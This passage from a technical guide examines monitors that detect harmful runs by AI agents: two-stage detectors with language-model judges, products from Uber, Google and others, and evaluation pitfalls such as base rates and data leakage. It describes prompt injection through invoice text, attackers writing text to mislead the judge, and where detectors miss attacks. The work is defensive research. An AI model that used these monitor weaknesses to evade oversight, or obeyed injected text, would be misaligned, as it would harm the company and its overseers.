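Human feedback can also mislead the policy. In retraining, Weiß and colleagues treat every alert as a false alarm unless an expert confirms it. This stops unverified alerts from counting as correct, but it relies on the expert having time to look. The clerk in the accounts department seldom opens the invoices, so most correct alerts would count as false, and the policy would learn to ignore fraud. It would be better to leave unreviewed alerts out of the training data.

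The reward should therefore come from something other than the detector that triggered the response. For the invoice agent, that could be a supplier's complaint or a bank's confirmation of who owns the account. This evidence takes weeks to arrive and is incomplete, because the company can't observe whether a blocked payment would have caused a loss. The company can fill some of the gaps by having someone thoroughly investigate a random sample of runs, including ones that raised no alert.

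### Training when harm is rare

A policy for the invoice agent would have only about ten harmful runs a month to learn from, which is far too few, so it has to be trained mostly in simulation. The accounts department could replay old invoices, as it would to set a baseline for a new version of the agent, but add fraudulent ones.

The simulation has to resemble the real system. To make their simulated alerts realistic, Hammar and Stadler recorded 21,000 time steps on an emulated network of 31 components, with artificial customers and three types of attacker. They also tested the finished policies on the emulated network, where conditions were more realistic than in the simulation. The most skilled attacker produced alert counts that mostly overlapped with those of ordinary traffic, and no policy can respond well to an attack that barely shows in its data, however long it trains in simulation.

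Simulations usually contain far more attacks than real life, which makes training faster but can distort the policy. Suppose half of the training runs are harmful, and a certain pattern is ten times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. A run with that pattern has a 91% chance of being harmful. If only one real run in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 1%, below the 2% at which holding a €500 payment becomes worthwhile. A policy that took its probabilities from the simulation would needlessly hold every such payment. The company can correct the probabilities if it knows the real base rate, at least roughly.

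Exploration is another reason to train in simulation, because training has to include actions that look bad to test whether they are. The deep Q-networks in *CyberForce* and in the work of Weiß and colleagues both began by choosing entirely at random, and the Weiß network still chose at random 10% of the time at the end of its exploration schedule. Random choices do little damage when the options are detectors. But at that 10% rate, an invoice monitor with the six actions above would take random actions on about 1,000 invoices a month, and would revoke credentials or isolate the agent on about 330 of them.

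Live trials are also slow. At two minutes per countermeasure, 1,300 trials on one device would take 43 hours, and a wrong choice would leave the malware running.

### Wrongful shutdown

Shutting down an agent that is behaving normally can do more harm than the shutdown was meant to prevent. If the monitor revokes the invoice agent's credentials on the last day of the month, hundreds of suppliers may go unpaid. A shutdown in the middle of a task can also leave the records inaccurate, for example if the agent has marked an invoice as paid but has not yet sent the money.

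The reward has to account for these harms. Hammar and Stadler set the penalty for blocking access before an intrusion had begun at 100, the same as for one time step under attack. Their policy still blocked access too early more often against a stealthy attacker than against a noisy one. When the evidence is weak, the defender has to accept either more wrongful shutdowns or more delay.

An attacker may want the agent shut down. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can probably make the agent behave strangely, and if strange behaviour is enough to revoke its credentials, that person can stop the company's payments at will. The harm from one wrongful shutdown then understates the problem, because the attacker can repeat it.

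The usual safeguard is to let the policy take only actions that are easy to reverse. Holding one draft affects one supplier, and the clerk can release it in a minute. Revoking credentials should need a person's approval, except where waiting could cause a loss too large to recover. Waiting for approval lengthens the containment time (the time from the alert until the agent can do no more harm), so while the clerk decides, the company can suspend the agent's payment rights and leave its other work running.

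A new policy should first run for a month or two without power to act, recording what it would have done. The company compares those choices with the clerk's decisions and with the cost-based threshold. If the policy does no better than the threshold, the company should keep the threshold, which is easier to explain and correct. If it does better, the company can let it control the mild actions, with a limit on how many runs it may interrupt per hour. Once the policy reaches the limit, a person takes over, because 50 interruptions in an hour probably mean that either the attack or the policy's mistake is too big to leave to the policy.

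## Combining cheap detectors with language-model review

An anomaly score can show that a run is unusual, but the clerk needs to know whether it is wrong. For example, the year-end reconciliation and a theft of supplier records can have the same score. A language-model judge reads a trace and decides whether the behaviour is acceptable. It can often distinguish the two because the trace includes what the clerk asked for. Judging every trace takes time and money, so several companies run a cheaper check on everything and send only suspicious runs to a judge.

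### What the second stage gains and loses

If the first stage sends 80% of harmful runs to the judge and the judge flags 90% of those, the two stages together catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of harmful runs, because a run raises an alert only if both stages flag it.

In return, the clerk gets far fewer false alerts. The detector in the first section flagged 70 of the month's 10,000 invoice runs, of which 8 were harmful. A judge that confirms 90% of those 8 and wrongly confirms 10% of the other 62 leaves about 13 alerts, of which about 7 are harmful. Precision rises from 11% to about 54%, but the system misses roughly one more harmful run.

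At €0.03 per trace, judging the 70 flagged runs costs about €2 a month and judging all 10,000 costs €300. The clerk's time costs more. Suppose a judge that reads every run catches 9 of the 10 frauds and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, leaving the clerk about 100 false alerts to check at €10 each. Judging everything then costs about €1,250 a month more than the two-stage design and catches 1.8 more frauds on average, so it is worthwhile only if a fraud costs more than about €700. The company could therefore send every draft above €700 to the judge, whatever its anomaly score.

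The multiplication is valid only if the 90% is the judge's recall on harmful runs that the first stage flagged, which may be quite different from its recall on harmful runs in general. In the case of the changed bank account, a judge that reads both account numbers has a good chance of detecting the mismatch, but a statistical first stage will probably classify the run as ordinary, so the judge will never read it.

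A judge also reads whatever the attacker wrote. The attacker could add to the hidden line in the invoice that the clerk has already approved the new account, and a judge might treat this as true.

### Uber's ADR

*ADR* (Agentic AI Detection and Response; Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its employees' laptops. It monitors AI agents, including coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code.

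A sensor on each laptop reads these assistants' history files once an hour. It reconstructs each session from the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and also records which tools and software packages were available. This takes 0.18 seconds on average. The record lets a monitor detect, for example, that a user asked for a summary of a support ticket but the agent read login keys and made a web request. Because the sensor runs hourly, the alert may come long after the request.

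The first stage is itself a language model, GPT-4o, with a short triage prompt and no learned baseline. It looks for signs such as typical injection phrases, requests involving credentials, and privilege changes, and it escalates ambiguous sessions. The second stage, running on Claude Sonnet 4, can look up a tool's source code, a library of known attack methods and the company's policies before it decides.

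Before deployment, a separate group of agents invents attacks and tests them in a sandbox. The system keeps the variants that progress furthest, look most natural and could do the most damage, then mutates and retests them. It adds successful attacks to the library of attack methods.

Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, with an average of 28.5 tool calls each. They compared it with three existing detectors. ALRPHFS matches behaviour against 301 stored attack patterns and sends only ambiguous cases to a language model. GuardAgent uses a language model to check actions against 47 security policies, and LlamaFirewall is Meta's guardrail for agents.

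| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | False alerts (of 260) | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ADR without triage | about 33 | 2 | $0.031 | 28.1 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

The comparison probably makes ADR look better than it is. Its attack library and the test use the same list of 17 attack techniques, whereas the researchers adapted the other three detectors from elsewhere. Zero false alerts in 260 tasks is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%. Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so that rate could still mean 100 false alerts a day.

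Triage misses about five attacks that the second stage would have caught on its own. It saves $0.007 per task, or about $70 a day at 10,000 sessions a day if production costs match the test. That is a small saving for a company of Uber's size, partly because a task that ends at triage still costs $0.017, compared with $0.029 for one that goes through the full process. Triage also saves time, since it clears 41% of tasks in 2.3 seconds each, and it avoided the two false alerts.

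The tools' source code and the attack library helped the second stage most. Without the source code, ADR's recall fell from 67% to 57%, and without the attack library it fell to 59%. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference. ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions, the category closest to overreach. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, it caught all 38 attacks and raised 3 false alerts on 55 harmless tasks.

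ADR has run at Uber for more than ten months and now covers over 7,200 computers. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real incidents and 49% were false. The other 17% were correct detections with no malicious intent behind them, mostly caused by Uber's own security testers. Long sessions on large codebases caused many of the false alerts.

ADR raised no false alerts in the test but many in deployment. Li and colleagues argue that many of these were cautious escalations of complicated but harmless sessions, not errors in the benchmark's sense, but analysts still had to read them. The study does not give the total number of alerts or estimate how many attacks were missed, so the deployment results include precision but not recall or a false-positive rate.

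Most of the real incidents involved passwords and keys that had accidentally left the company's network. An alert about a leaked password comes too late to stop the leak, so Uber added a filter that scans each prompt before it reaches the coding assistant. The filter looks for text patterns and unusually random strings, and uses no language model. Of the 212 distinct credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. The two-stage detector was less precise, with real incidents making up 34% of its alerts.

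ADR's designers list model updates and attackers who try to influence the judge among its risks. They fix the versions of the models and prompts and rerun their tests before changing either. This guards against accidental changes but protects much less against an attacker who writes text specifically for the judge.

### Google, CrowdStrike and Snowflake

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection also monitors AI agents, with a first stage closer to the baselines described earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models search the logs for outliers, then a second pass reasons about the flagged sessions and explains its verdict. A further layer can examine individual tool calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported that Google unveiled the service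 at Cloud Next 26. It was still in private preview in September 2026.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that lists a shop's stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks an explicit rule. The first pass flags the session for its call volume and repetition. The language model then identifies systematic scraping, reports it as critical with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

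A plain count of calls is enough to flag a session that reads the whole catalogue, as it is for the invoice agent that copies the supplier list one record at a time. The language model's verdict is harder to assess, because an employee doing a stocktake might make exactly the same calls. The model would need to know who the user is and whether they have a reason to want the whole catalogue.

Google's analysis runs outside the agent's live workflow, so it neither delays nor stops the call it examines, but a company can write code that reads the findings and blocks later calls. The invoice agent finishes in nine seconds, so it would probably have drafted the payment before any finding arrived, although the clerk might still receive the finding before the evening release. The agent would also have to run on Google's platform, with its prompts and outputs stored in the United States, which may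 rule out the service for some European accounts departments.

Two-stage checks can also run before an action. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes Policy Guardian, a component of the Gemini assistant that first applies quick rules to shell commands, scripts and file edits, then uses a language model to vet them before they execute. This can prevent harm, but the user has to wait for the language model's review.

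The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) announced a comparable product in November, with the detector planned for the fourth quarter. It is meant to learn the normal behaviour of each AI agent and its owner, and to send deviations to a group of AI agents for investigation, even when no rule has been broken. Neither Google Cloud's documentation nor CrowdStrike's announcement gives a recall, precision or false-positive rate, so buyers have no basis for comparing the two products with ADR or with each other.

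*Beyond the Prompt* describes a detector from the data company Snowflake that mainly looks for people who misuse AI agents for cyberattacks. It splits an agent's session into a sequence of events and sends suspicious items to a second stage for judgement. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from Snowflake's own data and confirmed 21 (3.4%) as dangerous. They found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work, 2 were candidates, and 26 needed more context.

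Security engineers at Snowflake probe systems and check permissions as part of their jobs, so low precision is unsurprising. The reviewers found that they could not rely on the model's confidence to tell whether somebody had authorised the work. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* also reports that added context improves accuracy. For the invoice agent, the equivalent context would be the reconciliation schedule and a list of suppliers that have recently changed banks.

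### Learning the permitted order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* combines a lightweight check and a language model in a different way. It monitors AI agents using only the tool calls and answers that a gateway records.

One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up valid symptom keywords, gets the recommended departments, and then fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry. From past runs, the system learns that the agent can fetch these two checklists in either order, but only after it gets the recommendation. The system cuts each run into short units, such as the steps that lead to orthopaedics, and a language model summarises similar units into rules. One rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

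A new run fails if one of its units has an unfamiliar order. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the content meets the rule, so a run that refers foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department also fails. The language model reads the runs that passed the order check, whereas in ADR it reads the runs that triage flagged.

Raising an alert when either the order check or the language model flags a run, rather than only when both do, greatly increases recall. If the order check catches 80% of harmful runs and the language model catches 90% of the harmful runs it reads, recall is 98% instead of 72%. But the model then has to read nearly every run, and the false alerts of the two checks add up.

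The tests covered the hospital agent and a procurement agent, with five language models. In all ten combinations, *TraceAegis* had a higher F1 score than the same model judging runs without the learned rules. The gain was largest for procurement requests that followed a familiar order but went to the wrong division. GPT-OSS-120B detected 13 of 150 such requests on its own and 130 with the rules. Without the split into units, the F1 score for the hospital agent fell from 0.95 to 0.50, below the 0.87 of the model on its own.

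False alerts remain a problem. With DeepSeek-V3, the published precision and recall imply about 10 false alerts on 300 harmless hospital runs and 21 on 300 harmless procurement runs. At the procurement rate of 7%, the accounts department would get about 700 false alerts a month.

In another test at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed an agent's workflow, for example by making it write its report before verifying the results. The study gives no false-alert figure for this test.

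The changed bank account might well go undetected. The order of calls is normal, and the language model is instructed to accept a condition if at least one pair of items is similar in meaning, but account numbers have no meaning to compare.

### Learning access rules

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) turns an AI agent's past runs into access rules that a program enforces at each tool call. The rules cover which call may follow which, what text each tool accepts, the hours of operation, and limits on input length and running time. A language model helps write the text patterns, but the program checks calls against them without a language-model judge, so it can stop a call before it takes effect.

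The researchers built AgentGuardian's rules for a research assistant and an IT support application from 60 harmless runs each. They then tested the rules on 40 more harmless runs and 10 violations per application. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless runs.

With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, and the true rate of false rejections from 4% to 19%. For the invoice agent, that false-rejection range means about 440 to 1,900 wrongly blocked runs a month. Both ranges allow only for chance. The researchers wrote all the test inputs themselves, for two applications, and some of the violations, such as an email address with two @ signs and a request for research from 2028, look more like typing errors than attacks.

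AgentGuardian also flagged six harmless requests that the researchers did not count as false rejections. In these, the agent's own model, GPT-4.1, had invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Blocking such runs is reasonable and helps catch malfunctions, but someone still has to deal with them. Including the false rejections, 14 of 80 harmless requests (17.5%) would have needed attention. With a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, the agents' failures of this kind rose from 6 to 37.

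People can read and correct rules, which is an advantage because the rules need checking for mistakes. Abaev and colleagues print a rule meant to limit file access to certain text files in two folders, but its last alternative accepts any path without spaces that ends in ".txt", so the folder limits have no effect. More examples help. Patterns learned from 10 runs accepted any text, while those learned from 60 were much stricter. But four of the eight false rejections came from legitimate workflows missing from the 60 runs, and the other four from unusually long inputs or running times.

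Patterns work badly on free text, as Abaev and colleagues acknowledge, because a harmful instruction can have the same form as a harmless one. Bank account numbers pose a similar problem. A pattern that accepts every valid account number also accepts the fraudster's, and a list of accounts seen in past runs would block every new supplier.

### What each approach needs and costs

| Approach | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Cost per run |
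|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical score, then a judge | Past runs for the baseline, full traces for the judge | Harmful runs that look ordinary | Almost nothing for most runs, perhaps $0.03 for a judged one |
| ADR | Full session records, tools' source code, a library of attacks | Abuse of permissions, attacks that triage clears | $0.024 on average in tests |
| *TraceAegis* | Past runs with a fairly stable order, tool inputs and outputs | Wrong values in a normal sequence | Language-model checks on most runs, no published figure |
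| AgentGuardian | Harmless runs that cover all legitimate variants | Harmful free text, valid values used wrongly | No judge, no published figure |

Learned call orders and access rules suit the invoice agent better than a coding assistant, because the invoice agent's three calls rarely vary. A coding assistant may approach every task differently, so a judge that reads the request is more useful there. To catch the changed bank account, the accounts department could spend about €300 a month on a judge that compares the two account numbers in every run. The rule suggested earlier, which blocks any mismatch, costs almost nothing, and no text in the invoice can override it.

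## Measuring detection: accuracy, AUROC and false alarms

Accuracy, the share of runs that a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when harm is rare. If 1% of runs are harmful, a program that never raises an alert is 99% accurate. The detector in the first section caught 8 of the month's 10 frauds among 10,000 invoices and raised 62 false alerts. It made 64 mistakes, including the two frauds it missed, so its accuracy was 99.36%. A program that never raised an alert would make only 10 mistakes and score 99.9%.

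Researchers often avoid this problem by making about half of their test runs harmful, so that a detector that never alerts scores only about 50%. But harmful runs, which make up 0.1% of the company's work, then determine about half of the accuracy figure, so it is a poor guide to how many alerts the clerk will get.

### Building AUROC by hand

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful runs above harmless ones. It is the fraction of pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless run, in which the harmful run scores higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. Suppose a detector gives four harmless runs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three harmful runs the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. These runs form 12 pairs. The harmful runs at 0.7 and 0.9 outscore all four harmless runs, and the one at 0.4 outscores three, so 11 pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.917.

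AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, we lower the threshold one score at a time, flag every run at or above it, and plot recall against the false-positive rate. The table also gives precision, first for these seven runs and then for a set with 100 copies of each harmless run.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Precision with 100 times as many harmless runs |
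|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 25% | 67% | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 25% | 75% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 50% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 43% | 0.7% |

The ROC curve has a height of 0.667 between false-positive rates of 0% and 25%, so the area under that part is 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.167. From 25% to 100% its height is 1, which adds 0.75. The total area is 0.917, the same AUROC we get by counting pairs.

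AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, and doubling every score would not change it. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores have different scales. But a company has to pick one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them, including many that no company would use.

### Equal AUROC, different results

Two hypothetical detectors for the invoice agent show how different rankings can give the same AUROC. Detector A scores 60% of frauds above every harmless run and ranks the other 40% no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Detector B also has an AUROC of 0.8, because it scores every fraud above 80% of harmless runs but below the other 20%. Those 20% may come from suppliers with odd invoices.

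If the clerk can check about 100 false alerts a month, the false-positive rate can be at most about 1%. At that rate, A catches 6 of the 10 frauds and B catches none. B would catch all 10 at a rate of 20%, but the clerk would have to check 2,000 harmless invoices a month.

Partial AUROC avoids this by measuring the area only up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing the area by the width of that range gives the average recall within it. Up to a false-positive rate of 1%, average recall is 0.60 for A and 0 for B. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends such bounded measures for security in general.

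*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations. Training one monitor for false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for a 10% rate, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alerts fell. This was an exploratory result on test data the researchers had already inspected, and a similar attempt at 5% cut recall from 72% to 57%. The result shows that choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can be a mistake, but not that this kind of training reliably helps.

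A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold, so it can show a fall in precision that leaves AUROC unchanged. In the table, recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC are the same for both sets of runs, but precision at a threshold of 0.4 falls from 75% to 2.9% when harmless runs become 100 times as common.

The area under a precision-recall curve is harder to compare between studies, because random guessing gives an area about equal to the proportion of attacks in the data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* reports an area of 0.974 on one dataset of agent sessions, but 86% of those sessions were attacks, so guessing would get about 0.86. When Abbasi and colleagues recalculated the area for an attack rate of 2%, their detector that used tool counts and general features had an area of only 0.232, despite its AUROC of 0.879.

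### From false-positive rate to false alerts

Let N be the number of runs, π the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. There are πN harmful runs, of which the detector flags πNR, and (1 − π)N harmless runs, of which it flags (1 − π)NF. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts a day (10 × 0.95) and about 500 false ones (9,990 × 0.05), so its precision is 1.9%. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 42 hours of work a day.

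Perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alerts would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson cites research on power stations and mills which suggests that operators have mostly lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false, but he found no such experiments on intrusion detection.

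Sommer and Paxson (2010) described a related problem in network anomaly detection, and Abbasi and colleagues apply it to agents. Most machine learning assumes a closed world, where the training data cover everything the program will have to recognise. A new kind of attack breaks that assumption, and so does a legitimate task the agent has never done before. Unfamiliar legitimate tasks raise the false-positive rate after deployment, which matters most in the formula.

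The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor evaluates whole runs or single tool calls. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and raises an alert if any call in a run is flagged. If its errors are independent, it will raise an alert on about 3% of harmless runs with three calls, but 98% of those with 400. A per-call error rate that is tolerable for the invoice agent would therefore make the monitor useless for a coding agent with such long runs.

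Recent monitors of AI agents are still far from the error rates needed when attacks are rare. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports that a language-model auditor caught 81.5% of unsafe runs on a public benchmark and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Using tuned rules to decide when to call the auditor lowered recall to 72.8% and the false-positive rate to 5.9%, and cut token use by more than two-thirds. If 10 of 10,000 runs were harmful, the auditor alone would give about 8 true alerts and 1,180 false ones, and the tuned version about 7 and 590. The tuned version looks better unless missing one more attack is worse than checking nearly 700 more false alerts.

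A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless runs, because some look much more suspicious than others. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. With the study's own mixture it was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

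Most published tests of such detectors don't account for the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of detectors for agent runs. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the runs. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share to test how detectors perform when attacks are rare.

### What a vendor's 7% could mean

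Figures from real companies are scarce, and the best-known are hard to interpret. According to Techzine, Codenotary, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, says it monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and that about 7% of them triggered a security, compliance or operational detection. That is about 210,000 detections a day. Codenotary does not say how many of them involved anything harmful.

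The 7% is an alert rate, πR + (1 − π)F in the notation above. It is consistent with software that makes no mistakes when 7% of interactions are problematic, and with software that has a 7% false-positive rate when none are. If one interaction in 1,000 were harmful and the software caught them all, 3,000 of the 210,000 detections would be real, a precision of 1.4%.

The detected problems include repeated retries and excessive token use as well as exposed passwords, so many detections may be correct without involving a security incident. A company should not use the 7% as its base rate of harm, although a vendor has an interest in readers doing so.

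### When training and test data overlap

Test results overstate a detector's performance if information from the test data reached it during training, a problem called leakage. In the simplest case, the same run appears in both the training and test sets, but a shared task can be enough. If eight versions of an agent process the same invoice and six of the runs are used for training, the training data already contains most of what is in the two runs left for testing.

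*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, published in May 2026, measured how much this can matter for monitors of AI agents. It represents each session as a graph with a node for each tool call. Two calls are linked if they are consecutive, or if text from the earlier call's answer reappears in the later call's input. In principle, the second kind of link could expose the changed bank account, because the account number comes from the database in an honest draft and from the attachment in the fraudulent one. But the program that draws the links skips answers longer than 1,000 characters, so it would skip the invoice agent's 1,900-character attachment.

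The study described each call by its metadata (the tool's name, a number computed from the call's input, and the length of the answer) and its content (embeddings of the input and the answer). Three neural networks used the links between calls and a fourth ignored them. Four standard classifiers also received the content embeddings, averaged and otherwise pooled over the session. All the models learned from labelled attacks and classified each session only after its last call.

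The main data came from RAS-Eval and consisted of 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones across 80 tasks. The study used 70% of the data for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. It split the data once at random and once by task, keeping all sessions of a task together so that every test task was new to the detector.

This choice changed the results more than most choices of model did. It accounts for the fall in AUROC from 0.898 to 0.640 with metadata, and for the smaller fall with content. The study's explanation is that a detector can learn which tools and inputs belong to which task, and recognise the task instead of the attack. The number computed from the input probably makes this easier, since identical inputs always produce the same number. The 0.640 is uncertain because repeated runs varied widely (standard deviation 0.106).

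Splitting by task does not always make such a difference. When Abbasi and colleagues split their synthetic runs this way, no detector's AUROC changed measurably. All tasks in one of their domains use the same tools, so the tools reveal little about the task. Holding out a whole domain, along with its tools, lowered several detectors' scores.

The table gives results from the tool-call study on new tasks, with content embeddings and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column applies the published rates to 10,000 runs, 10 of them harmful.

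| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | True / false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees built one after another) | 0.975 | 93% | 7.1% | 9 / 709 |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 97% | 19.1% | 10 / 1,908 |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 87% | 12.8% | 9 / 1,279 |
| GraphSAGE (best network with links) | 0.917 | 77% | 10.7% | 8 / 1,069 |
| Network without links | 0.896 | 77% | 14.3% | 8 / 1,429 |

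XGBoost and the random forest have almost the same AUROC, but at this threshold the random forest would raise nearly three times as many false alerts. The links between calls added little, since logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, matched the best network that used those links.

On ATBench, a second collection of 999 usable sessions with subtler attacks and often only two or three calls each, the best AUROC was 0.784. Merging both collections and adding harmless sessions from a third source raised it to 0.986. According to the study, the added sessions came from a different agent framework, so the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the source.

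The results on new tasks may be too high as well. The harmless RAS-Eval sessions came from eight language models, whereas every attack ran on one, glm-4-flash. A detector that reads text could score well by learning that model's style. The study found that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a session, but it could not rule out that the embeddings did.

It also tested whether learning from harmless sessions first would reduce the need for labelled attacks, which would help a company with no recorded fraud. With a tenth of the RAS-Eval labels, this extra step instead lowered AUROC from 0.80 to 0.69. The step did not use an autoencoder, so the result is only weak evidence against the autoencoders described earlier.

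Leakage is an old problem in security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 leading papers on malware, network intrusion and similar topics, none of them on AI agents, and found leakage at least partly present in 73% of them. One common mistake was to compute word weights or embeddings from the whole dataset before splitting it. Another was to ignore dates, so that a detector was trained on later data than it was tested on. The accounts department can avoid the second mistake by training on invoices up to June and testing on those from July onwards. It can also keep some suppliers out of the training data.

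### Synthetic attacks that are easy to spot

Even a clean split between training and test data does not help if the whole dataset contains clues that real attacks lack. Arp and colleagues tested an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Its recall was 96%, and the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, recall fell to 85%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

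The stock phrases that Abbasi and colleagues found in synthetic agent runs are the same kind of clue. In the training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless runs but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A plain search for those five phrases had an AUROC of 0.998, better than nearly any trained detector.

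However, that search detects the test's own wording, which a fraudster has no reason to use, rather than hijacking. The same phrases also appeared in 95% of runs where the attack failed and the agent carried on as normal.

AlignmentCheck, a detector in Meta's LlamaFirewall, was not trained on either collection and did better across the two than the detectors that were. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, without seeing the tools' outputs. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was about 0.93, while detectors trained on the synthetic runs did no better than guessing there. This figure may be slightly high, because Meta had itself used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck.

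AlignmentCheck's false alert rate still depended heavily on the data. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo runs but 31% of harmless synthetic ones. At an attack rate of 2%, precision would be 32% on the AgentDojo runs and 5% on the synthetic ones. A company that knew only one of these results could badly misjudge how many false alerts it would have to review.

### A detector that cleared nothing

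Training data with too few harmless runs can harm a detector as much as data with obvious attacks. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to detect multi-step attacks by AI agents, in which each step may look innocent. The training set had 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The detector had a false-positive rate of 66.7%. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites this rate correctly but wrongly lists the detector as a set of decision trees.

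That rate comes from a test of 30 traces, half of them harmful. The model called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious and the other 5 "suspicious". It called 9 of the 15 harmful traces malicious and the other 6 suspicious. If a company treated both labels as alerts, recall and the false-positive rate would both be 100%. If it treated only "malicious" as an alert, harmless traces would trigger alerts slightly more often than harmful ones.

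It labelled one agent's trace malicious when the agent had queried a database, made a PDF and emailed a report. It labelled another agent's trace only suspicious, even though that agent had read a password file and sent data to an attacker's website.

Training had raised the same model's score on 70 multiple-choice security questions from 43% to 74%, but knowing what an attack is called is a different skill from telling whether a trace contains one.

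Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which he estimates was about attacks. The explanation is plausible, although the 90% is hard to reconcile with his own breakdown, where nearly a quarter of the examples come from collections on helpfulness and factual accuracy. He also tried a longer prompt explaining that most company workflows are harmless, with an example of one, but the results did not change. He concludes that prompting cannot correct the bias, but one prompt tested on 30 traces is weak evidence for that. With only 15 harmless traces, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%, though even 38% is far too high for a company.

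### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Choosing a detector's threshold from its test scores can also inflate its measured recall. In the example with seven runs, someone who has seen the scores would naturally choose 0.4, the lowest score among the three harmful runs. This threshold catches all three with one false alert, so the reported recall is 100%. If a fourth harmful run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so there is a one-in-four chance that it scores lowest and is missed. The expected recall on new runs is therefore 75%.

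The test underestimates false alerts for the same reason. A threshold just above the highest of four harmless scores produces no false alerts in the test, but would flag one in five new harmless runs on average. The error shrinks with more data. With 100 harmful runs instead of three, the expected recall would be 99%.

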